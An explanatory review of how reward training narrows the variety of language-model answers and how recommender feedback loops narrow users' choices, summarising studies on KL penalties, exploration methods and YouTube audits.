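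Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied a version of the problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. Their model, a single-layer Transformer, wrote routes between pairs of points in a network of 100 nodes. It first learned to imitate ten sample routes for each training pair, then received a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 for an invalid one. Assuming that the choice of next step depends only on the current node and the destination, they proved that once the model makes no mistakes, further updates without the penalty are expected to leave its choices among valid steps at least as uneven as before. This is because each update still strengthens whichever valid route the model happened to write.

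In their experiment, the number of distinct valid routes in 100 attempts kept falling until the model gave only one route per pair. Further training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. With the penalty, the model kept many routes but made more mistakes on the training pairs.

d'Aliberti and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary language models. They built ModeBench, a set of tasks with several valid solutions each, such as colouring a network so that neighbouring points differ. A program checks whether an answer is right and also identifies which solution it is, so a reworded answer doesn't count as a new one. Their main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

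This probability fell in 14 of 15 comparisons after Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was trained with three algorithms on five kinds of task. On the Python tasks, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22.

Much stronger models also give few different answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, coloured the networks correctly in all 1,024 attempts, eight at each of 128 problems, but eight attempts produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred valid outputs, 512 attempts produced between one and four of them. These figures don't show that reward training caused the lack of variety, because the researchers had no earlier versions of the model for comparison.

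### One try and many tries

Researchers often measure a model's range with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability P, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

Training can raise a model's average benchmark score with one try per problem while lowering it with many tries. Suppose a model knows two methods, X, which solves six of ten problems, and Y, which solves the other four. It can't tell in advance which method a problem needs, so it picks one at random on each try. On average, it solves 50% of the problems with one try each and 99.6% with eight. If training makes it use X every time, it solves 60% with one try, but still only 60% with a thousand. The average reward for a single try has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, so training on that reward favours the change.

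Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, observed this kind of reversal when they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to write database queries. On Bird, the benchmark they trained for, GRPO without a penalty raised the share of problems solved on a single try from 42.4% to 58.5%, but lowered the share solved within 16 tries from 75.0% to 67.7%. Models trained without a penalty, or with the usual one, could still solve only about 85% of the problems that the starting model could.

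### Whether the penalty protects variety

Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual KL penalty preserves variety if the starting model is reasonably capable. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that the same penalty destroys variety because this form of KL divergence is "mode-seeking", meaning that it pushes a model towards a single likely solution. They propose "mass-covering" penalties, which reverse the comparison or make it symmetrical. The reversed penalty, KL(starting model ‖ new model), becomes very large if the new model almost never gives an answer that the starting model often gave.

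The table shows the percentage of problems that the Llama models solved when allowed several tries. All the trained models were trained on Bird, so the results on Spider (another database benchmark) and maths show how training affected other skills.

| Penalty during training | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, 16 tries | Maths, 8 to 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
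| None (GRPO) | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Usual | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Reversed | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The usual penalty helped on Bird, made no difference on Spider and was worse than no penalty on maths. The reversed penalty did much better on tasks other than the training task. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the penalty, because the researchers also changed which questions it applied to. They used the reversed penalty only on questions that the starting model already answered correctly in at least six of eight tries, and trained on the rest with the reward alone.

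The mode-seeking argument describes what happens when a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, has to approximate one with two humps. Minimising the usual divergence puts the curve over one hump. A language model doesn't have this limitation, because it can give high probability to two very different answers. If training reaches the optimum, the exp(reward ÷ β) formula applies, and equally rewarded answers keep the relative probabilities they had before training.

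Reversing the penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy can still take nearly all the probability if its advantage in reward is large enough relative to β. For the earlier 50/50 example, the formula in that proof gives 81/19 at β = 0.05 and 95/5 at β = 0.01, compared with 88/12 and more than 99.9% to A under the usual penalty. The reversed penalty is gentler, especially when β is small, but both concentrate the model on A.

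Like other critics of the usual penalty, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that it keeps the model near its starting point without stopping it from settling on one high-reward answer. Their alternative, distribution matching, gives each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(reward ÷ α), where α is a constant they set at around 1. Training then penalises the squared difference between these targets and the model's relative weighting of the answers. For two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the targets at α = 1 would be about 52% and 48%.

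They tested the method on problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where valid solutions are plentiful but good ones are rare. Solution quality was measured as a percentage of what a conventional solver achieved. On problems in text, the method scored 43.9% and GRPO scored 40.1%. On problems with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. Average accuracy on maths tests was 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

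These results show improvements in quality, but they are weaker evidence about variety, which the researchers infer from quality. Their model chose tokens less randomly than the GRPO model did, which they interpret as confidence in a structured solution. The rewards in these tasks also vary with the quality of the route, so the optimum favours some valid answers over others. Wang and colleagues studied a case in which every valid route earned the same reward, so the penalty could preserve much more variety.

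d'Aliberti and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths. Stronger penalties preserved more variety but lowered the chance of a correct answer within eight tries, and the starting model's own variety set the ceiling. That agrees with both the formula and Wang and colleagues' experiment. The usual penalty can protect variety if the starting model has some, if good answers earn similar rewards and if β is large enough, but it may cost accuracy.

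### Training for variety directly

To get past the limit of the starting model, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution when the model first finds it. The model then practises all the stored solutions equally often, however rarely it found them. On the smallest model they trained, this replay method produced a 90% higher success rate within eight tries than a standard algorithm, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Models trained with replay were also more likely to have at least one answer among eight that still worked after the researchers removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient in a meal-planning problem. However, replay can keep only the solutions that the model finds, and a solution is not valuable just because it is different, since it may be riskier or more expensive than the familiar one.

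Tasks need another approach when no program can identify their solutions. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that gives a model numbered roles and rewards each role for answering differently from the others, as long as the answer passes a quality threshold. Without the threshold, the model could earn the reward with irrelevant or malformed answers. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model.

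### When only one answer is correct

Variety has little value where one answer is correct. For example, someone who asks for Einstein's birthday wants a single date. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* allows for this, because the model answers as usual when it is not given a role number.

Maths problems are a better test, because they usually have one right answer but several ways to reach it. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained two models on maths with GRPO and measured the share of problems they solved within 8 to 64 tries, averaged over seven test sets. For Llama, this share fell from 55.1% to 51.8%, while average accuracy on a single try rose by less than one point. Variety was still useful for problems with one right answer, because a model that repeats the same faulty method gets the problem wrong on every try.

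For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger maths model, the average rose from 65.4% to 67.7%, so reward training doesn't always reduce what a model can solve in many tries. The score did fall by almost seven points on each of the two hardest sets, which come from a competition for American school students. But each set has only 30 problems, so the model solved just two fewer per set.

Extra attempts also help only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can recognise the right one. A person who reads one database query and runs it benefits from the rise from 42.4% to 58.5% and is unaffected by the fall at 16 tries. For a company that generates many candidates and tests them all, the fall matters more.

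### Similarity between different models

Mode collapse makes a single model repetitive. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argued that different models also give similar answers, which mode collapse within each model wouldn't necessarily cause. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models 50 times each to write a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

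Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and reanalysed answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the older ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older ones, so one metaphor dominated and the many others were rare. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

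Jiang and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, and treated values above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally differ a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river very often. These tests also can't show whether the similarity comes from reward training or from the text that all the models learned from.

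Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers, so at least some of the missing variety is available without retraining. On ModeBench, different models tended to settle on different solutions, and combining two models' answers covered more solutions than either model produced alone.

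## How feedback loops narrow choices over time

When a recommender retrains, it learns from choices that its earlier lists influenced. This feedback loop can narrow people's choices in two ways. The system gathers evidence only about the items it shows, so an item that does poorly at first may never be shown again. People's tastes may also shift towards whatever they keep seeing. These problems need different remedies, and either can occur without the other.

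### Items that never get a second chance

Suppose a system has two items. Users would click item A 50% of the time and item B 60% of the time, but the system doesn't know this. It shows each item once, then always shows the one with the higher observed click rate.

Suppose users click item A 50% of the time and item B 60% of the time, and a system shows each item once, then always shows the one with the higher observed click rate. There is a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 chance that users click A and ignore B in those first two views. A's observed rate is then 100% and B's is 0%. A's rate will fall towards 50% as the system keeps showing it, but the first click keeps it above zero. The system therefore never shows B again and never collects the data needed to correct B's rate. Over the next 1,000 views, it will get about 500 clicks on average, instead of the 600 it would get by showing B.

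The full risk is higher than 20% because users may also ignore both items at first, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the system breaks ties at random, the first item to get a click then wins permanently, and that item is A about 45% of the time. This raises the risk to about 29%, before counting cases in which both items got an early click and B later had a run of bad luck.

When the system overrates an item, the error tends to correct itself, because the system shows that item often and the new data bring the estimate down. If it underrates an item, it stops showing it and gets no new data to correct the estimate. Retraining can therefore reduce the overestimates that Smith and Winkler described while leaving good items ranked too low.

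More evidence at the start helps. If the system showed each item 100 times before choosing, A would be ahead only about 7% of the time. But that would take 100 million views for a catalogue of a million items, plus another 100 for each new item that arrived.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this problem with many users and items. "Algorithmic confounding" is the paper's term for training on behaviour that earlier recommendations have influenced. The simulation toolkit *T-RECS* (2021) includes a version of the experiment in which simulated users pick one item from each list, knowing only roughly how much they will enjoy it. Each recommender runs in two modes, training once or retraining repeatedly on the users' new choices. Comparing the modes isolates the effect of the feedback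 loop.

Some similarity between users is harmless, since a perfect recommender would show a film to everyone who would love it. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared their results with recommendations that matched users' true preferences. Confounding made users more alike than those ideal recommendations did, and the researchers found no corresponding gain in how much users got out of the items.

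*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulates the feedback loop for 50 rounds on four datasets of film, music and product ratings. In each round, every user gets a list of 30 items, picks one at random and rates it, usually highly. The algorithms then retrain on the new ratings. Because the users choose at random, their tastes cannot change, so any narrowing must come from the lists and the retraining.

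Almost every algorithm concentrated its recommendations on fewer items over time, although a neural model called NeuMF did the opposite on the smallest dataset. The recommended items also became more popular than the growing number of ratings alone could explain. On Epinions, a dataset with about as many users as items, random recommendations would have added roughly one rating per item in each round, but the popularity of the recommended items rose markedly faster.

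Holzleitner and colleagues also tested two ways of re-ranking the lists. One moves less popular items up. The other is a form of Steck's calibration that matches the popularity, rather than the genres, of the items a person usually chooses. On the larger film dataset, both methods kept popularity bias down for all 50 rounds, but only when the re-ranking strongly influenced the list. On Epinions, where each user had rated only a tiny fraction of the items, the effect was often small.

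### Exploration

Re-ranking by popularity gives neglected items another chance only indirectly. The direct remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing options that do not currently score highest, to learn about them.

The simplest method is to show a random item in a fixed share of views, say 10%. In the two-item example, the system will eventually learn that B is better. Half of the random views still go to A, so 5% of all views have a click rate of 50% instead of 60%. The system therefore loses about 5 clicks per 1,000 views, compared with 100 if it is stuck on A.

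Exploration loses few clicks here because the two items are almost equally good. In a real catalogue, most items suit any particular person badly. If the best item has a click rate of 60% and a random one has a rate of 10%, showing random items in 10% of views loses 50 clicks per 1,000 views, or about 8% of the total. A better method explores mainly the items that could plausibly be the best.

Thompson sampling does this by drawing a plausible click rate for each item and showing the item with the highest draw. The less evidence there is about an item, the more its draws vary. If the system began by treating all click rates as equally likely, then after the unlucky start, with one click for A and none for B, B has a one in six chance of being shown next.

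Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods instead add a bonus for uncertainty to each item's observed rate. In the version that Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, used, the score is

observed click rate + √(2 × ln f(t) ÷ n)

where n is the number of times the system has shown the item, t is the number of rounds so far, and f(t) = 1 + t × (ln t)². An item's bonus shrinks each time the system shows it and grows slowly while it waits. In the example, B gets its second showing by the sixth view at the latest, even if users click A every time.

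Both methods explore less as evidence builds up, so exploration lowers the score less over time. Random exploration at a fixed rate lowers the score by the same amount every day, but it keeps checking items that the other methods would by then rarely select.

Exploration worsens results immediately, while its benefit comes later and is harder to measure. In a typical live test, a company explores with one group of users and compares them with a control group. If one model learns from both groups' clicks, exploring with the first group also improves the recommendations for the control group. The comparison then captures the immediate harm but misses much of the benefit.

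The click rate fell by more than a third in the pass Culture test, which gives a rough idea of what a live service might lose. But Ibrahim and colleagues combined random draws with a much stronger emphasis on variety, so exploration alone may have reduced it far less. The test also lasted only ten days, which was too short to find out whether the extra information would help later.

### When exposure changes tastes

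So far, each item has had a fixed chance of a click, which the system only had to discover. Jiang and colleagues studied what happens if recommendations also change what users want. They represent a user's interest in an item as a number, positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. Each time the system shows the item, that number can go up or down.

A user's interests are called "degenerate" if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. The degeneracy is strong if the interests eventually pass any given distance from the start and stay beyond it, and weak if they pass any given distance at some point but may come back.

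In the simplest version, for a single item,

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If b is zero and k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and passes 100 within 50 showings. If k is −0.1, the same interest shrinks to about 0.005 over the same 50 showings. Except at extreme values of k, the outcome depends on whether k is positive or negative, that is, whether existing interest strengthens or weakens with each showing.

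Jiang and colleagues then allowed for chance and proved that weak degeneracy follows if interest always has some probability of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some probability of falling when it is below it. This condition is too mild to reveal much. Even a person whose interest nearly always returns to its usual level can meet it, and over an infinite time their randomly varying interest will still pass any limit at some point.

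Strong degeneracy also requires that a single showing change interest by no more than a fixed amount, that strong interests keep growing on average by at least some minimum, and that strong dislikes keep deepening in the same way. These conditions describe a real runaway process, but they assume that people never tire of what they like.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated one user and 100 items for 5,000 rounds, with the system showing five items per round. A user with an interest of 0 in an item clicked it half the time, and a user with an interest of 1 clicked it 73% of the time. After each showing, the interest moved by a fixed step of up to 0.01, whose size and direction depended on the item. For an item with the largest step, a click raised the interest by 0.01 and not clicking lowered it by 0.01. If the system kept showing such an item, an interest of 1 would typically reach about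 5 after 500 showings, raising the chance of a click above 99%.

The researchers compared five ways of choosing which items to recommend. One system chose at random, one used UCB and one used Thompson sampling. An "oracle" was given the user's exact current interests and showed the five items that interested them most. An "optimal oracle" showed the five items whose appeal grew fastest. With every system except the random one, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. The optimal oracle changed the user's interests fastest, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. Under these assumptions, more accurate predictions make this narrowing worse.

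For about half the items, the step had the opposite sign, so a click made the user less interested. Jiang and colleagues say that all the interests in the simulation become extreme, but their theorem on strong degeneracy doesn't apply to these items, because a strong interest in one of them tends to weaken. The five items that took over were those that clicks made more appealing.

Exploration slowed the narrowing in some cases and sped it up in others. UCB slowed it, especially with thousands of items, because it had to try every item before repeating any. But a small amount of random noise in the oracle's choices sped it up by uncovering items whose appeal grew even faster than that of the current favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down again. If interest is self-reinforcing, even a system that chooses at random from a fixed set of items will eventually push the user's interests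 to extremes.

The other remedy is a steady supply of new items. Otherwise, the system must show at least one item endlessly, so in theory the supply has to grow at least in proportion to time. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, random choice and UCB largely stopped the drift when the pool grew from 100 items to 600. Thompson sampling needed the pool to grow to about 50,000. The two oracles pushed the user to extremes in both cases.

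A steady supply of new posts may not protect social media platforms from this narrowing, because what Jiang and colleagues call "items" can also be categories, and the number of categories hardly grows. A football fan may never see the same video twice and still see nothing but football.

### Noise, boredom and lost interest

People are less consistent than these models assume. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, asked whether inconsistency alone would break the loop. They added random noise that averaged zero to a similar simulated user's interests. The noise slowed the growth of the interests but didn't stop it, because the loop still pushed them up on average.

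Losing interest altogether had a different effect. In a second model, each interest had a probability q of being reset in any round, either completely or in part. A person might have finished a home renovation, for example, and no longer want videos about tiling. With complete resets, the average interest stays below

average step × (1 ÷ q − 1)

The average step was 0.005. If a reset happens once in 1,000 rounds on average, the limit is about 5, which gives a 99% chance of a click. If it happens once in 100 rounds on average, the limit is about 0.5 and the chance is 62%. The limit held in simulations with four ways of choosing items, including Thompson sampling and random choice.

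Occasional boredom can therefore turn a runaway feedback loop into a mild one. Khritankov and Pilkevich did not estimate from real behaviour how often people lose interest, so the simulations cannot show which case is more realistic.

### Preference amplification at Facebook

In both of these models, a person's reaction to one item can't be used to predict their reaction to similar items, although real recommenders depend on such predictions. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) analyses matrix factorisation, a more realistic system that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. The system is more likely to recommend items with higher scores. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook.

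In one model, users are more likely to like high-scoring items than the system predicts, and less likely to like low-scoring ones. The difference is largest for moderate interests, because people with firm opinions change little. For a moderately impressionable user and an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. The system therefore raises the score when it learns from the user's reactions. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88.1% and the true chance is 88.6%, so the score changes little.

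If the items are varied enough, the only state that doesn't change is one where the user has no preferences. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that anyone who starts with a preference moves further from that state with every update. They did not prove how fast this happens, and the result follows fairly directly from the assumption that tastes are a little stronger than the system predicts, whatever it predicts.

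The simulations included a small class of problematic items, such as violent or sexual content, and users inclined to like them. Even when these items made up only 0.1% of 100,000 items, the system became more and more likely to recommend them. Ordinary items with similar features led the system to them. Recommendations narrowed more slowly when the system adjusted less to each reaction.

Kalimeris and colleagues then ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They identified people for whom more than 25% of the videos in a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed but some users might find objectionable. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these people and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and their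 likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

For these users, the highest-scoring videos were evidently not the ones that produced the most engagement overall, which is evidence against relying on the score alone. But the experiment did not measure whether the recommender had changed anyone's tastes. People may have disliked the videos from the start and interacted more once there were fewer of them. The experiment also tested demoting one kind of content, which is different from exploration.

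### The diversity paradox

Some studies have found that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but the group's consumption less varied. Researchers call this the diversity paradox, but the two effects are compatible, as the example of the four listeners who all came to share artists A and B shows.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (October 2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate different rates of adoption, meaning how much customers rely on the recommender's list. After 24 simulated months, the average individual Gini coefficient was between 11% and 35% lower at full adoption than at zero adoption, depending on the recommender, so people spread their purchases more evenly over the product categories they bought from. Almost all of this change came from medium and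 heavy buyers. But collective diversity fell with most recommenders, by up to 28%.

In their February 2026 study, Barlacchi and colleagues trained eight recommenders on real records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners, then simulated two years, retraining the recommenders at the end of each month. Each simulated person made as many choices per day as in the real data. The researchers tested adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each simulation five times. The table shows how the results after two years changed as adoption rose from 0 to 1.

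| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini | Small changes | Sharp fall with every recommender |
| Collective Gini | Rise with most recommenders, from 0.71 to 0.95 for SpectralCF | Small and irregular changes |
| Overlap between users (Jaccard) | More than doubled for three recommenders | Rose by 15% at most |

With the SpectralCF recommender on Amazon, purchases of coffee were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. ItemKNN, a simpler method that recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, led some Amazon customers and Last.fm listeners to niche items instead. The effect on collective diversity therefore depends heavily on the recommender and the market.

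The study can't show how much of the concentration comes from the feedback loop and how much from a narrow starting point, because it has no simulation in which a recommender trains only once. Three recommenders were already narrow before the simulation began. SpectralCF's lists covered only 1.7% of the Amazon catalogue, or about 25 of 1,448 items. DCN-V2 and BPR, the other two recommenders with the sharpest rise in collective Gini, covered 4.1% and 7.5%. The remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. If all purchases were split equally among 25 items, the collective Gini would be 0.98, so a recommender as narrow as SpectralCF would concentrate demand at full adoption even if it never retrained.

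### Whether the loop narrows each person's choices

When Barlacchi and colleagues kept the adoption rate fixed and followed their simulation month by month, the individual Gini rose with every recommender on both datasets. They conclude that the feedback loop steadily erodes individual diversity, and that the gains in their earlier comparison were illusory.

The two findings are compatible. In the following invented example, the figures are average individual Gini coefficients.

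| | Month 1 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows the recommender | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Everybody follows it | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Consumption becomes less even over time in both rows, but in month 24 it is still more even among people who follow the recommender, so calling the gain "illusory" is too strong.

Barlacchi and colleagues report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody picks from the recommender's list. They also say that the decline follows a similar course whatever the adoption rate. If the same decline happens without the recommender, following its advice cannot be the cause.

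At zero adoption, the narrowing probably comes from how the simulated people choose for themselves. Of the items they consider, 40% are generally popular, 40% are ones they have often chosen before, and only 20% are new to them. The simulation updates these items every month to reflect the latest choices, so habit and popularity form a feedback loop even without a recommender.

Recommenders may still narrow what people consume. At full adoption, people never choose for themselves, so the decline in diversity must come from the recommended lists or from how the study measures diversity. The comparison shows only that the recommenders narrowed consumption about as fast as the habits the researchers built into their simulated people. Recommenders would look worse by comparison if real people explore more than the simulated ones when left alone, and better if they explore less.

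The individual Gini is also a flawed measure because it leaves out items a person hasn't consumed, so it can rise when someone explores. A listener who has played two songs ten times each has a Gini of 0. If they then try three new songs once each, it rises to 0.47, which would count as a loss of diversity in the study.

The coefficient can also rise because the record gets longer. Suppose someone always plays four songs in the proportions 7 to 1 to 1 to 1. After the first play, their Gini is 0 because the record contains only one song. As plays accumulate, it approaches 0.45, though their taste has not changed. The simulation starts with six months of real records, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. At every adoption rate, some of the decline in individual diversity may therefore come from longer records. The number of different items each person chose in a month would be a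 better test of narrowing.

The evidence on collective diversity is stronger. Following the recommenders made demand more concentrated in the Amazon simulations but made little difference in the Last.fm ones. On Amazon, concentration initially rose faster at higher adoption rates, and users became more alike. Zero adoption is a proper comparison here because its result differs from the one at full adoption. The collective Gini also counts items that nobody buys.

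### Recommenders built on language models

Language models add a new source of error to the feedback loop because they can invent evidence about users. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) found 116 leading-conference papers on recommenders that use language models. Only four were from 2023, while 39 were from the first five months of 2026.

In some of these systems, the language model ranks the items itself. In others, it writes a profile of each user from their past choices, or guesses which of two items a person would prefer when neither has any recorded users. The system adds that guess to its training data as though the person had made the choice. A profile might contain an occupation that nothing in the user's history supports. If the system recommends items to match that occupation and the user picks one, the next round of training will contain a real choice that seems to confirm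 it.

Park and colleagues simulated this process over several periods, using real datasets. At the end of each period, they added the recommended items to the training data as if users had consumed them. They report that the language models could increase the bias towards popular items and introduce false signals, and that what different users saw gradually became polarised and self-reinforcing.

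By default, every new entry in the training data is a recommendation. This is an extreme case because real users ignore most of what they see. The framework also allows a mixture, for example half recommendations and half choices from the real records, which is closer to how people use such services.

A language model might also help items that never get a second chance. It can guess a new book's appeal from its description before anyone has clicked on it, whereas a system that relies only on clicks has no data about the book. But the guess is useful only if the system then shows the book to some people and learns from their reactions. If the system treats the guess as fact, readers may never see a book that the language model underrates.

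## Whether recommenders narrow what people see

A simulation can show that a recommender might narrow people's choices, but not that it does, because simulated users behave as their designers decide. Studies of real platforms record what people actually saw or chose, but researchers have difficulty deciding what to compare those records with.

### Three comparisons

Whether a recommender narrows what someone sees depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a video app's recommendations to one viewer cover nine subjects per hundred videos, the same as a year ago. A chronological feed from the channels she follows would cover twelve. With only a search box, she would look up the same few things and cover six. The recommender has narrowed her range by a quarter compared with the chronological feed, widened it by half compared with search, and left it unchanged compared with last year.

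A platform deciding whether to offer a chronological feed needs to compare what a viewer sees from the recommender with what she would see in that feed. Working out whether the software or the viewer is responsible for her narrow range requires a comparison with what she would choose unaided. Comparing her range with last year's can reveal a feedback loop, but the result also reflects everything else that has changed in her life and misses any narrowing that happened before the records began.

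Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological feed, which is only as varied as the accounts a person follows. For someone who follows only three football clubs, almost any recommender would look broad by comparison.

Research on YouTube had produced conflicting answers by 2023. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes two groups of earlier studies. In audits, bots or volunteers followed YouTube's recommendations blindly, and the recommendations leaned to one political side. In panel studies, researchers tracked real viewers for months and found that their viewing of radical videos did not increase on average. Neither method shows what the same viewers would have watched if they had ignored the recommendations.

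### Bots that copy a viewer

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to study YouTube's recommendations. They started from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022, and picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 were mostly centrist and 93 contained a lot of far-right material. Far-right histories made up 1.12% of the full set, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two.

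For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same viewing record for each bot. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The second always played the top video in the sidebar, the third played a random one of the top 30 in the sidebar, and the fourth played a random one of the top 15 on the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those of the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. The researchers gave every channel a partisan score. The standard deviation across videos is 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counts as far-right. In their regression, the baseline gap between the person's path and the recommended path was 0.047 for homepage videos, 0.029 for the top sidebar video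 and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap, so 40 of them would add about 0.1. The regression explained at most 7% of the variation, so individual paths differed widely from the average.

The results were similar in a comparable experiment with far-left viewers, and in a version where the bots for the 17 heaviest far-right viewers also subscribed to those viewers' favourite channels.

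This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not push viewers of partisan videos towards ever more partisan ones. It is weaker evidence about what people would choose without recommendations. The real viewers saw recommendations beside every video and probably clicked on some of them, so the experiment compares people who sometimes followed recommendations with bots that always did. If the recommender had introduced someone to a far-right channel in 2020, the study would count that person's later visits as their own preference.

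People also choose videos differently from these bots. A viewer who wants far-right videos can pick the only one among 30 suggestions, whereas the random bot would usually miss it. The results show what YouTube offered in general, and a person could still choose very one-sided viewing from the same suggestions.

### How fast recommendations forget

The same researchers tested how long old viewing habits keep affecting recommendations. They had bots watch 30 videos from the history of a far-right viewer and then switch to the history of a centrist one. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos remained there until the test ended, 90 videos after the switch.

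Other bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching. Their sidebar adjusted just as quickly, but their homepage took longer. A likely reason is that the sidebar depends mostly on the video now playing, while the homepage draws on the account's history.

Someone who watches two videos a day would take about two weeks to watch thirty. The bots went through several months' worth of viewing in two or three days, so the test can't show whether time matters as well as the number of videos. It also leaves out one part of the feedback loop that Jiang and colleagues simulated, the effect of exposure on what a person wants, because bots have no tastes to change. The bots switched to centrist videos because the researchers programmed them to, and a real viewer might never have switched.

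### Steering YouTube towards the news

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could broaden YouTube's recommendations without the company's cooperation. They played news videos in a hidden browser tab so that YouTube would count them as part of the user's history. The videos came from 39 news outlets that expert ratings had classed as reliable and not strongly partisan.

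They began with 8,600 sock puppets, automated browsers that imitate real users. The sock puppets replayed the viewing histories of 215 people, with different amounts of news added. Adding one news video multiplied the share of news in the recommendations by 1.27, and adding 20 multiplied it by 2.90. When the added videos equalled 80% of the person's own history, the share rose more than fivefold.

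The researchers then recruited 2,142 Americans who used YouTube more than once a week and asked them to install a browser extension for four weeks. In the second and third weeks, the extension played a news video in the background every ten minutes for one group. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change. The researchers excluded people who removed the extension early or watched very little, which left 1,188 participants.

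| News as a share of videos, background-video group | Week 1 | Weeks 2–3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

Both figures changed little in the control group. The banner had no measurable effect on how much news people watched, and only 12.7% of those who saw it clicked its "Watch News" button. People in the background-video group did not use YouTube any less.

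The figures for week 4 are harder to interpret. The extension had stopped playing news, and people watched less than half as much of it as in the previous two weeks, even though news made up a higher share of YouTube's recommendations than before. Yu and colleagues point out that week 4 fell over Christmas or New Year for most participants. Whatever caused the drop, the higher share of news in the recommendations was not enough to keep viewing at its peak.

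Yu and colleagues also argue that recommendations influence viewing more than viewing influences recommendations. A rise of one percentage point in the share of news recommended went with a rise of 0.16 points in the share watched, while the reverse effect was 0.02 points. These figures are not directly comparable, because the extension recorded about 50 recommendations for every video people watched. An average over so many items probably varies less from day to day, so one point is a bigger change in what YouTube recommends than in what a person watches.

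### What people pick from a list

The extension recorded both the videos YouTube offered and the ones people played, which the browsing panels could not do. The table gives the average political slant of news and political videos for conservative participants. Zero is neutral, and positive numbers mean a rightward slant.

| Participants | Offered, week 1 | Watched, week 1 | Offered, week 4 | Watched, week 4 |
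|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Very conservative | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

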